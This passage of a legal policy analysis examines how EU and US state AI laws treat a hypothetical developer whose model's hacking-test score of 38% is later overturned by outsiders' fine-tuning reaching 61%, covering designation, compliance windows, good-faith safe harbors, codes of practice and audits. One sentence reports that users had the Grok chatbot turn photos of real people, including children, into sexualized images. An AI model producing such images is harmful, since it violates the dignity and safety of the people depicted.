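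The Act sets transition periods for other cases, such as models released before August 2025. According to the European Commission's FAQ, its proposal to amend the Act also included a six-month period for providers that had to add technical features to existing generative AI systems to make them detectable. A court would probably infer from these provisions that a newly designated provider has no transition period.

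M's developer would then be in breach on the first day, whatever it did. In practice it would usually have some warning, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles it to a hearing before the Commission takes a decision against it. The Commission can also choose not to pursue a provider that is working hard to comply, and it can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. But the hearing has no fixed length, and a Commission promise not to pursue a provider would not bind a national court in a dispute between private parties.

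### What a lawsuit does to the clock

Challenging a designation in court does not pause the compliance period. Under the EU treaties, the designation stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. To get a suspension, the provider must show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the provider's interests against the public's.

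Amazon's store was among the first 19 services that the Commission designated under the DSA, on April 25, 2023. Amazon sued, and asked the EU's General Court to suspend its duties to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling and to publish an advertising archive until the case was decided. On September 27, 2023, the court's president suspended only the archive duty, because Amazon could not make commercial information secret again after publishing it. The Commission appealed, and on March 27, 2024, the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension. The judge accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in avoiding what could be years of delay to the DSA's protections. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the operators of Pornhub and XVideos also failed to have the archive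 duty suspended.

Amazon lost its main case in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), the judges accepted that the duties could be expensive and could "require complex technical solutions", but held that preventing systemic risks justified them. Amazon has appealed, and so has the Commission. Despite winning, the Commission thinks the judges should not have allowed Amazon to challenge certain provisions of the DSA, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). The fashion retailer Zalando, which the Commission designated on the same day as Amazon, lost in September 2025 and also appealed. All these appeals were still pending in October 2026, three and a half years after the designations.

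ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has also failed so far to overturn its gatekeeper designation under the DMA. The General Court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024, a month before the duties began, and dismissed the company's case that July. On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it reject ByteDance's appeal. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, and observers expect their ruling within months.

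That ruling could also affect how much evidence AI providers need to rebut the AI Act's presumption for models above the compute threshold, which is similar to the DMA's. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would let a company rebut the DMA's presumption by showing with a "high degree of plausibility" that it is not a gatekeeper. Biondi's opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments, and the judges may not adopt it.

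A successful challenge can come too late to help. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Meta's Marketplace because the Commission had not properly analyzed changes Meta made in July 2023, according to Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*. The Commission had already taken Marketplace off its list in April 2025, Euronews (2026) reported.

The case of Stripchat, an adult video site, is close to the reverse of an overturned below-threshold finding. The Commission designated it in 2023 based on about 62 million monthly EU users, twice the provider's own figure. In August 2024 the provider recalculated the number for the same period as about 37 million, below the threshold, according to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The General Court still upheld the designation in October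 2026 because the Commission was entitled to rely on the information it had when it decided, according to PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*. The Commission had already ended the designation in May 2025, and the duties lapsed four months later.

The same reasoning would hurt M's developer if someone discovered after the designation that the outside team's tuning data contained copies of the test tasks. The designation would still have been lawful when the Commission made it, and the developer would have to ask for a reassessment.

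### Whether a developer should get time

No developer can do all of the work well in a few days. Protecting a model's weights against theft may require changing access to them across the company, and a thorough evaluation needs specialists whom M's developer may not employ. A developer that must file everything at once will probably file superficial documents. It may also have tested M as carefully as its competitors tested their models, and if so, it seems harsh to put it in breach on the day it learns of its mistake.

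However, M already has the ability the outside team found, and an attacker can use it whether or not the developer was at fault. Publication may increase the danger. The tuning method was public before M's release, but attackers can now learn from the outside team's result that it works on M. The weeks after the finding is overturned could therefore be riskier than the eight months before, and a compliance window would postpone the provider's duties during those weeks.

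Good faith is a reason not to fine a developer for past conduct, but it has little bearing on how fast the developer should act now. Security work takes months, which is a reason to allow months for that work, but not for reporting a test score or switching off a feature.

### Duties in stages

A compromise would be to require a report at once, interim safeguards within days and full documentation within months. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, works partly this way. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, according to Slaughter and May (2026), while under the law as adopted its main duties apply from December 2027. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.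 An early version of California's 2024 AI safety bill also set a 30-day reporting deadline for developers that had wrongly judged a model exempt.

For M, suppose the developer has three days to report the 61% result, 14 days to add interim safeguards and four months to complete the rest. The report takes little effort, and the developer can use it to explain why it doubts the result.

The safeguards are harder because they depend on how people obtain M. If customers can use M only through the developer's service, the developer can block fine-tuning, the method that produced the 61%, and watch for accounts that appear to be planning attacks. Two weeks is realistic for changes like these. During an 18-day outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a new variant after SecureBio found that an earlier one rarely refused. If anyone can download M's weights, new safeguards won't affect the copies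 people already have.

If the result turns out to be wrong, interim safeguards that block customers from fine-tuning M or using it for security work will also have hurt legitimate users needlessly. The safeguards should therefore lapse if the Commission has not designated the model within a fixed time.

Documentation, the last stage, benefits most from extra time, but the documents may still miss the real danger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok, the chatbot available on its platform. Users had Grok turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualized images.

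To compare the designs, suppose M came out on September 1, 2025, the outside team published its result on May 1, 2026, and the Commission notified the developer of the designation on October 1, 2026.

| Design | First safeguards due | All duties due | Days from the 61% result to first safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act as written, no window | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | 153 |
| Four months, as in the DSA | February 1, 2027 | February 1, 2027 | 276 |
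| Six months, as in the DMA | April 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | 335 |
| Stages, all counted from designation | October 15, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | 167 |
| Stages, with the report and safeguards counted from the result | May 15, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | 14 |

If the stages run from designation, M's safeguards arrive 109 days earlier than under a four-month window, but two weeks later than the AI Act formally requires. Starting the first two stages at the test result saves another 153 days, because users are no longer exposed while the Commission deliberates. This would need new legislation or a voluntary commitment, since the stricter rules currently don't apply to the developer before designation. It would also need a definition of a credible result. Otherwise, any outsider could force two weeks of urgent work on a developer by publishing a high score.

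If the developer sued over the October designation and the case moved at the pace of Amazon's, the General Court would rule in late April 2029, more than three and a half years after M's release. The developer would have a weaker claim to a suspension than Amazon had. Amazon was concerned about having to publish commercial information, whereas the duties in Article 55 mostly involve internal work and reports to the authorities. EU judges also rarely treat the cost of compliance as irreparable harm.

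## Good-faith protection for developers who tested and documented

A compliance window would help M's developer after M's designation, but it would not settle whether the developer should be held responsible for the eight months before. A safe harbor, which spares a party a penalty or liability if it met stated conditions, could settle that. M's developer would qualify if it had tested M honestly and kept a record of the work, even though it got the wrong answer. In 2024 California lawmakers drafted such a rule for developers that had wrongly judged a model harmless, but deleted it before the bill reached the governor.

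### An exemption that developers certified themselves

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and computing that cost more than $100 million. M is far too small for that, so suppose instead that its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, with all other facts unchanged.

The June 5, 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" if it had reasonable assurance that its model lacked any hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. This assurance had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included enabling weapons that cause mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million in damage to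 critical infrastructure. Reasonable assurance meant less than "full certainty or practical certainty".

The exemption was a below-threshold finding with legal force. The bill excused developers of exempt models from its main duties, such as protecting the model against theft, being able to shut it down and writing a detailed safety protocol. Developers filed their claim with the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created, but did not need its approval.

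A developer could claim the exemption before training if the model would be no more capable in general than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities, or than another exempt model. If later testing overturned the finding for one model, every model that had qualified by comparison with it would have lost its basis for the exemption too. General capability is also a poor guide to a specific skill such as hacking.

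Developers that trained a model without an exemption had to test it afterwards and could then claim an exemption based on the results. They had to certify the basis for the claim, the testing method and the results no later than 30 days after launch. M's developer would most likely have used this route, since its 38% result came from testing the finished model.

Both certifications were made under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury requires willfully stating something the speaker knows to be false, so an honest mistake does not normally qualify. But the state's penal code treats an unqualified statement as knowingly false if the speaker does not know it to be true. An executive who swore without qualification that M had no hazardous capability, based only on the 38% score, would have taken a risk. Swearing to the score, the methods used and the methods left out would have been much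 safer.

### Thirty days from the end of training

Under the bill's error clause, a developer that made a good-faith error about an exemption still counted as compliant if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties for non-exempt models.

This would not have helped M's developer. Suppose M's training ended on July 1, 2025, two months before its release on September 1. The deadline for reporting an error would have been July 31, before anyone outside the company could use M. The outside team published its 61% result on May 1, 2026, 274 days after that deadline.

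The short deadline makes sense for the errors that the clause covered. The clause appears in the subsection on exemptions claimed before training, when the developer could only predict what the model would be able to do. Once training ended, the developer could test the model and report the error if its prediction was wrong. Stopping was also easy at that stage because the model had few users, if any. The bill had no matching clause for an exemption based on tests of the finished model.

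The rest of the bill also offered no way to report a late discovery and regain protection. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but these were events such as theft of the model's weights or unauthorized use of a hazardous capability, not high test scores. Lawmakers could have started the 30 days at the discovery, which would have covered M, but the condition of stopping would then have been far more burdensome, because M's developer would have had to cut off eight months' worth of customers.

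### Weaknesses that another developer had already found

With the error clause out of reach, M's case would have turned on whether the exemption was unreasonable. A developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption kept all the duties it thought it had escaped. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer failed to take into account reasonably foreseeable weaknesses in its testing, and those weaknesses led to the wrong conclusion. A weakness was reasonably foreseeable if one of the following had already identified it by the time of the model's release:

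- another developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model;
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, or the Frontier Model Division;
- an independent standards or testing organization that NIST or the Division had cited.

Before M's release, another developer had published the tuning method that produced the 61% result. M's developer could argue that the publication described a way to improve a model, not a weakness in anyone's tests. This argument is weak, because a method that raises scores sharply shows that tests without it can produce scores that are too low. The argument would be stronger if the other developer's model was much weaker than M, since the bill counted only comparable models.

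The bill's definition of a hazardous capability would have made the defense even harder. It included capabilities that appear only after outside experts fine-tune a model to demonstrate them, which is close to what the outside team did. The developer's objection that the team had tested a modified model would therefore have mostly failed. The bill also required developers claiming the exemption to allow for modifications after training. M's developer would probably have lost, and its eight months of not meeting the stricter duties would have been a breach.

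This test is easier to apply than a general test of whether a developer acted carefully, because it depends on who knew what on a known date. But it could be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. The bill said "identified", not "published", so a weakness that a rival had found and kept to itself would have counted against M's developer, although a court might have refused to call such a weakness foreseeable. Research by university teams would not have counted unless a listed body had taken it up, so the gains that Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured could have been widely known without making the weakness foreseeable.

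If someone had instead invented the tuning method in January 2026, four months after M's release, nobody could have identified the weakness by the release date. The exemption would have been reasonable, and the developer would have committed no breach up to then. But an exemption applied if a developer "can provide reasonable assurance", and M's developer could no longer do so after seeing the 61%, which suggests that the exemption would have ended. The bill set no procedure for ending it and no compliance window. It also framed most duties as steps to take before training or release, which M's developer could no longer do on time.

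### Why lawmakers removed the exemption

The exemption lasted only until the bill reached its next committee. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, gives two reasons for abolishing it. The committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed, and it quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber argued that a developer had to train a model to learn whether it qualified, but could not train the model until it had decided whether it qualified.

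The Chamber overstated the problem. The June 5 text allowed a developer to meet the ordinary duties, train a model without an exemption, and claim the exemption later based on tests. The catch-22 applied only to developers that also wanted to avoid those duties during training.

The committee's other reason was stronger. The bill assumed that models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely on their developers' word. Elsewhere the analysis gives another reason to doubt such claims. The bill left the original developer responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee the safety of all those versions. It noted that, according to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples.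 The committee estimated this at roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion. If both figures are right, fine-tuning can start to change a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth as much text as was used to train it.

After the change, every developer above the size line had the same duties, so an overturned finding could no longer move a model between categories. The question became whether the release had been reasonable. The California Legislature's July 3 text required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, to put reasonable safeguards in place and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It had no clause on good-faith errors, so a developer with an honest but false test result would have had to argue that the risk looked reasonable when it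 released the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill on September 29, 2024. In the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. The original M, which is small but good at hacking tasks, is the kind of model he described. The passages of the message that the legislature later reprinted do not mention good-faith errors, and the exemption had been removed three months before the veto.

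### Honest statements under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It does not exempt harmless models. It bans materially false or misleading statements, and for large developers the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. An exception protects honest developers if they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable under the circumstances.

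Lawmakers added the exception late, as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Business groups also asked for at least 60 days to cure a violation before facing a penalty, but they did not get it.

A statement has to pass both halves of the exception. Sincere belief is not enough if no reasonable developer would have made the claim, and a reasonable-sounding claim does not qualify if the developer knew that it was false. For the large version of M, the result depends on the wording:

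| What the developer published about M | Position under SB 53 after the 61% result |
|---|---|
| M scored 38% with these prompts and tools and without fine-tuning | True, so the developer does not need the exception |
| M cannot reach the capability threshold | False; protected only if it was reasonable to claim this without fine-tuning |
| The developer elicited M's full capabilities | False; good faith is hard to show if the developer knew that it had not tried fine-tuning |

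The exception therefore favors developers that describe their tests precisely, but it could also favor those that write as little as possible. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. Developers have less room to stay silent in formal documents, since the law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summarize their risk assessments and the results for each new frontier model. But a summary can be too vague to prove false, and according to the committee's analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

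The good-faith exception covers only honest statements, not a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to fine-tune every model before release but skipped that step for M, it committed a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. A developer can reduce this risk by promising less in its framework.

SB 53 also requires little of M's developer after the 61% result. Developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but M's weights have not changed. They must also report critical safety incidents, but most of these require actual death, injury or other harm, which a test score does not cause. M's developer could therefore leave its old report on its website without a correction. If it repeated the old claim in May 2026, after learning of the new result, it could no longer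 easily say it was acting in good faith.

### Texas and violations found by testing

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, bars courts from holding a developer liable for a violation it discovered through its own testing. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to expose its flaws. The same protection applies if the developer learned of the violation from another person's feedback or by following state guidelines. It also covers violations found through an internal review, if the developer substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as NIST's.

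The Act adds a 60-day cure period. The state attorney general must notify the developer in writing of the alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general can't sue if the developer fixes the violation within that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent another.

As written, the defense is generous. It sets no standard for the quality of the testing, and unlike the error clause in SB 1047, it does not require the developer to report the violation or stop operating the system. Because feedback from others counts, a developer that had barely tested its system could still claim the defense after an outsider reported a problem. The Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise.

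However, the Act has little to do with dangerous capabilities. Its prohibitions for private developers mostly depend on intent. Developers may not build systems that deliberately encourage suicide, violence or crime, that are intended to discriminate unlawfully, or whose sole purpose is to violate constitutional rights or produce child sexual abuse material. Other rules restrict government use of social scoring and biometric identification. The Act contains no capability threshold, so M's 61% score on hacking tasks does not violate it, whatever the developer knew, and the developer would not need the defense.

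The focus on intent also means the defense is rarely needed. Testing can reveal that a system discriminates or encourages crime, but there is usually no violation to excuse unless the developer intended this. The defense would matter more in a law that based duties on what a model can do, and so would its lack of any quality standard. If California had adopted it together with the June 5 version of SB 1047, M's developer could have relied on the outside team's result as feedback and escaped liability for eight months of missing safeguards, whether it had tested M for six months or an afternoon.

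### What the record should show

A safe harbor for honest testing can work only if there is evidence of the testing. The June 5 text of SB 1047 is a good starting point. It required safety protocols to identify the tests and the results that would give reasonable assurance, and to explain how the tests accounted for fine-tuning by outside experts and for a margin of safety. The description had to be detailed enough for third parties to repeat the procedure, and this requirement stayed in the bill after the exemption was removed.

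The bill did not expressly require developers to record how hard they had tried or which known methods they had left out. An investigator would need both to separate a careless test from a sound miss. A fuller record would have five parts:

| Part of the record | What it should contain | What M's developer would have had to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The exact version tested, whether it refused dangerous requests, the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts per task | The complete setup behind the 38% |
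| Effort | Staff time and computing used to raise the score, compared with what a capable attacker could spend | How long it kept trying, and why it stopped |
| Fine-tuning | Data, computing and resulting score, or the reason for leaving it out | That it had not used the published method |
| Known gaps | Methods that were public at release and that the developer did not try | The other developer's publication, if it knew of it |
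| Margin for error | The most that untried methods are likely to add, with evidence | Grounds for believing that this was less than 12 points |

The entry on the margin might have prevented the mistake. The developer could have looked for evidence by testing an earlier model twice, once in the usual way and once with every method available. If the earlier model had scored at least a third higher on the thorough test, the developer would have had no grounds for placing M below the threshold. The developer could reply that these gains shrink as models improve, but it would have had to support that claim before the release.

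The entry on known gaps is risky for the developer because it is a written admission that the company knew of a better method. The Texas attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics and any known limitations while investigating a complaint, and other enforcers would ask for similar records. A safe harbor has to offer enough protection that developers will still write the entry. Under SB 1047, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer did not take a foreseeable weakness into account. A developer that listed the tuning method and explained why it would add little to M's score could at least have argued that it had taken the weakness into account. Listing a method without giving a reason should not be enough, or developers would add long lists of untried methods to every record.

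If the law judges the developer by what was foreseeable at release, an explanation written after the 61% result is worth little. The developer should therefore file the record with an authority or an independent party by the day of the release.

Publishing everything would be unwise because detailed instructions for bringing out a model's hacking ability would also help attackers. SB 53 has a workable rule for the documents it covers, which lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security but requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. Under such a rule, a full record of M's September 2025 tests would still exist in May 2026, when the outside team's result made it important.

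### Whether a safe harbor rewards the cheapest test

A developer that wants only legal protection will look for the cheapest test that meets the conditions and document it thoroughly. Critics can fairly object that this turns testing into paperwork, and that thorough records of a weak test are worse than no records because they look like evidence of safety. The Texas defense is open to this objection because it applies to any discovery made through any testing.

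SB 1047 was less vulnerable, because its test for foreseeable weaknesses depended on what others had found. A developer that used only a cheap method would have lost its protection once a competitor identified the flaw, even if it had not read the competitor's work. The June 5 text also directed the Division, when drafting model jury instructions, to consider a developer's rigor. Jurors might have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of comparable developers and asked whether it had measured the risks as accurately as the state of the art allowed.

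But a standard based on what other developers have found is only as demanding as the most thorough developer's testing. If no developer fine-tunes its models in tests, none will discover how much fine-tuning adds, and testing without it will still count as reasonable. This is a realistic worry, since several of the safety policies that METR reviewed do not promise full elicitation. Including NIST and outside testing organizations helped, since they have no model to sell, but only if they test as thoroughly as an attacker would.

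A better rule would make the required margin depend on how thoroughly the developer tested. Suppose an authority told developers that had used only prompting to double their measured score, and developers that had also fine-tuned to increase theirs by 15%. A developer that measured 30% with prompting alone would report 60%, which is above M's threshold of 50%. If it had also fine-tuned and measured 40%, it would report 46% and stay below the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to test more thoroughly, because the weaker test could bring stricter duties. M's 38% would have counted as 76%, and to avoid that result the developer would have had to try fine-tuning, perhaps with the method that the outside team later used.

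The figures of double and 15% are invented, and setting real ones would be difficult. The authority would need to run both cheap and thorough tests on several models, and its figures would go out of date as methods improved. A very poor test would also pass, since a developer that measured only 10% could double it and still report 20%. The rule would therefore also need a list of minimum methods, and outsiders would have to repeat some of the tests to check that developers had run them competently. If an outside team followed the developer's record and got a much higher score, the developer should lose its protection.

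The cost of thorough testing is a weak reason to accept less for models of this size, because Wei and colleagues needed so little computing. Removing the safe harbor would not solve the problem of cheap tests either. If developers faced the same penalty however thoroughly they tested, they would have little reason to record known gaps, and investigators would have less evidence of what they did.

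A good testing record should protect a developer only for what it did before it learned of the later result. A safe harbor for late discoveries could adopt a milder version of the condition in SB 1047's error clause, requiring a report and interim safeguards within days instead of a complete stop. If M's developer failed to provide them, it would lose the protection from the day it learned of the result, however carefully it had tested M before release.

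## Codes of practice, audits and certificates when later tests contradict them

M's developer has so far relied on its own records to show that it tested M properly. It may also be able to cite an outside endorsement, such as a code of practice that regulators accept, a technical standard or a clean audit report. Under EU law and new laws in California and Illinois, an endorsement can help show how a developer behaved, but none of these laws treats it as proof of what the model can do.

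### What a code and a standard prove

A code of practice under the AI Act is a set of commitments that providers can choose to sign. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code to show that they meet their duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers that don't sign can use other methods, but they have to convince the Commission that those methods are adequate.

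A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal duties the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards concerned high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so M's developer could not expect to benefit from this presumption soon.

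Suppose a harmonised standard for capability testing existed, M's developer followed it, and the outside team then obtained its 61%. The developer would only have to show that it had followed the standard. The Commission would have to prove that the developer had not followed it, that the standard did not cover the disputed duty, or that the developer had breached the Act anyway.

A signatory of the Code has less protection. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission can therefore weigh a signatory's adherence against the new result without overcoming a presumption of compliance. Signing still has a practical benefit, because the Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories follow the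 Code, while other providers can expect more requests for information. Before fining any provider, the Commission would probably have to prove the infringement, as it must in competition cases.

The 61% result alone does not prove a breach, since even the state-of-the-art evaluations that Article 55 requires can miss an ability. The Commission would have to show what such an evaluation would have included at the time. The developer also could not use its adherence to a code or standard to argue that M is below 50%, because codes and standards concern the provider's duties, not the model's abilities.

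In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard did not bind the Irish courts on how to establish whether crushed rock complied with it, or as of what time. A builder had bought the rock, which was supposed to meet an Irish version of the European standard, and blamed a mineral in it when the floors and ceilings of the finished building cracked. The case was a contract dispute, so it does not settle what the Commission may do, but it suggests that a party cannot exclude a later test just because the standard prescribes a different one.

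### What the Code requires of signatories

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, so M's developer has no duties under it before M's designation. Suppose instead that M's training took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and that the developer signed the Code and accepted M's classification as a systemic-risk model. The developer's safety framework, which the Code requires, set 50% on the cyber tasks as the start of the next risk tier. The release date is still September 1, 2025, and the outside result still arrives on May 1, 2026.

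An appendix to the chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what the relevant attackers could do, which for some may include fine-tuning the model. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, "that goes beyond best practice", according to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers. M's developer therefore could not excuse itself by arguing that few competitors used the published tuning method. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practices. Signatories may use less advanced methods only where these can conclusively rule out the risk, and a score 12 points below the line does not conclusively rule it out.

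Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, and have qualified independent evaluators test the model. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory can skip outside evaluators if it cannot find a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to another model that has already been shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, so a signatory that tested its model weakly could count as similarly safe because of a low score that an outside evaluator might have corrected.

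Signatories must keep monitoring the model after release. As part of this, METR's draft has the developer give outside evaluators the model's most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards. This access makes it more likely that someone will overturn a finding.

In its Model Report, a signatory explains to the Commission's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Such grounds include serious incidents, major improvements in evaluation methods and other signs that the assessment was materially inaccurate. The signatory must then also repeat its full risk assessment and, if the risk is no longer acceptable, add safeguards and assess the model again.

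### Whether a signatory has breached anything

Whether M's developer was in breach before the outside result depends mostly on when the tuning method became public:

| When the tuning method became public | Developer's position before May 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before M's release, as in the original example | Probable breach of the elicitation commitment from the start |
| January 2026 | No breach at release; possible breach later for not retesting M with the new method |
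| May 1, 2026, together with the outside result | No breach, if the developer followed every other step |

The last case is the only one in which the developer followed every step and still missed the ability. It probably did not breach the Act either, since Article 55 also refers to the state of the art. The Commission could still argue that the Act required something the Code left out, but it would have to identify what that was. The developer's weakest point is its safety margin, which proved too small when the outside team raised the score by 23 points. But if the developer had based the margin on evidence from earlier models, it could argue that the margin was reasonable at the time.

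Even in the first case, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act but not for breaching the Code alone, which is voluntary. A signatory that skipped fine-tuning could no longer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. It would have to show in some other way that its testing was adequate, which would be difficult if it had ignored a published method. Commitments under the Code can also affect the size of a fine.

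A developer that did not update the Model Report after May 1 would breach the Code in all three cases, however well it had tested M before release. It would probably also breach the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, as METR quotes them, the risk assessment and mitigation required by Article 55 "must be carried out continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". A developer that knows about a credible 61% result and still relies on its own 38% result has stopped assessing the risk.

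The Code requires this update within a reasonable time but doesn't set a number of days. The developer could use some of that time to check whether the team's tuning data contained copies of the test tasks. It could easily defend taking three weeks for such checks, but not going six months without an update. The duty to update applies once the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed, so it cannot wait until it is certain.

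Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but this rule would not have exposed M's hidden ability. The update would have been due around March 1, 2026, two months before the outside result. METR's draft, which follows the Code here, makes an exception for models whose capabilities have not changed, and M's capabilities had not changed. The developer might make the same argument after May 1, since M's weights were still the same. That argument should fail, because the duty to update after a material inaccuracy does not require any change in the model, and Samwald and colleagues tell readers to interpret the commitments in light of their purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the chapter, also considers purpose alongside wording and context.

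### California's two audit laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. Developers do not have to hire these auditors.

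SB 813 is the only one of the three American laws that addresses an audit's effect in court. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI model caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If someone used M to break into a hospital network and the hospital sued, M's developer could present its clean audit and the hospital could present the 61%, and neither would have to overcome a presumption. The provision also covers unfavorable audits, so if the auditor had warned that nobody had tried fine-tuning and the developer had released M anyway, the hospital could use the audit against the developer.

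The provision covers only lawsuits over harm. If the state attorney general fined the developer under SB 53 for misleading claims about M, SB 813 would not determine how much weight the audit had, although the developer could cite the audit as evidence that its claims were reasonable. Under SB 813, failing to comply with one of its standards also does not create liability by itself.

An auditor does not automatically lose its status if its conclusion proves wrong. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing auditors must consider matters such as failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. A careful audit that reached the wrong conclusion involves none of these, but a careless one might involve several. The law does not address whether an auditor's earlier reports lose their value when it loses its status.

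The second law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The outside team that tested M would probably not have to register, because it measured the model's ability rather than examining the developer's controls.

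AB 1405 does not specify the effect of a mistaken audit. It mainly adds evidence, because auditors must describe the limits of each audit, including anything within its scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their access, and must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years. If M's auditor had been asked to review the capability tests but had not checked the effect of fine-tuning, it would have to disclose this in its report. A reader could then see that the 61% result did not contradict anything the auditor had verified.

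An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at Skadden. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires yearly independent audits from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53, so it would cover only a version of M trained with more than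 10^26 operations.

Suppose such a version came out on September 1, 2028, the auditor issued a clean report that December, and the outside team published its 61% figure on May 1, 2029. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which largely matches SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and misleading statements. It must report any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, but it doesn't have to test the model itself.

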